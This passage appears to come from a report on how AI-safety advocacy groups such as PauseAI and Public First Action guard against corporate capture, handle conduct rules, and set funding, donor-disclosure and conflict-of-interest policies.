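Organisers worry about losing control of a movement. A PauseAI volunteer in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Another commenter on PauseAI's post passed on a fear that AI companies could take over the demand for a treaty by setting up a sham self-regulatory body, winning an exemption for their own "safety research" and using the treaty to stop everyone else. PauseAI replied that a single clear demand makes such a takeover easier to notice. As an example, a director of PauseAI Australia described raising a volunteer's idea at a meeting of national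 chapters. The volunteer had suggested ethical investment guidelines that would consider companies' contribution to catastrophic risk. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies might create a sham self-regulatory body, and gave examples from corporate greenwashing.

### Safeguards

PauseAI's formal safeguards mostly concern conduct. Its chapters must follow a charter and a code of conduct, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. PauseAI also promises to publicly disown anyone who advocates violence. The Center for AI Safety applied a similar standard to its own staff when it parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", referring to AI companies' labs. Sherman later said he regretted the wording.

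Funding rules can force a group to turn down large donations. Da Rui and Fournes list "diverse funding sources" among PauseAI's protections but do not set a maximum share for any donor. PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 over three years and expected its money to last only until October 2026, so a strict cap could have forced it to refuse a gift it needed to survive. Caps also affect rich groups. Public First Action had raised about $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June 2026. If it had limited each donor to 20% of its income, it could have accepted only about $15 million of Anthropic's $40 million at that point.

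A group that refuses company money has to decide whether to refuse money from the company's employees and investors too. The Sierra Club's 2010 ban covered fossil fuel executives as well as their firms. An AI safety group with the same rule could still take millions from an Anthropic engineer or early investor. If it refused those donors too, it would also lose the OpenAI employees who have funded opposition to their company president's political campaign. A rule in the group's bylaws is also harder to abandon than a promise, such as Global Action to End Smoking's promise to refuse tobacco money.

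Publishing a donor list lets lawmakers judge a group's independence for themselves, but it also helps opponents. Leicht says senior Trump administration officials were already watching safety groups' funding in 2025 and readily dismissed advice they could link to the field's major donors. A group that hides its donors gives such officials less to cite but risks the kind of disclosure that hurt the Sierra Club.

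Written terms can also limit what a particular relationship with a company allows. Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending its donation on elections, but that restriction doesn't protect the group's freedom to criticise Anthropic. EDF's agreement with McDonald's did protect EDF's freedom to criticise the company, and a safety group that tests a company's models could ask for the same right. The group would probably have to keep some of what it learned confidential, as EDF later agreed to do with its partners' data.

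Funding rules do not address conflicts of interest that arise from career plans. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to soften her criticism of the company even if her employer has never taken its money.
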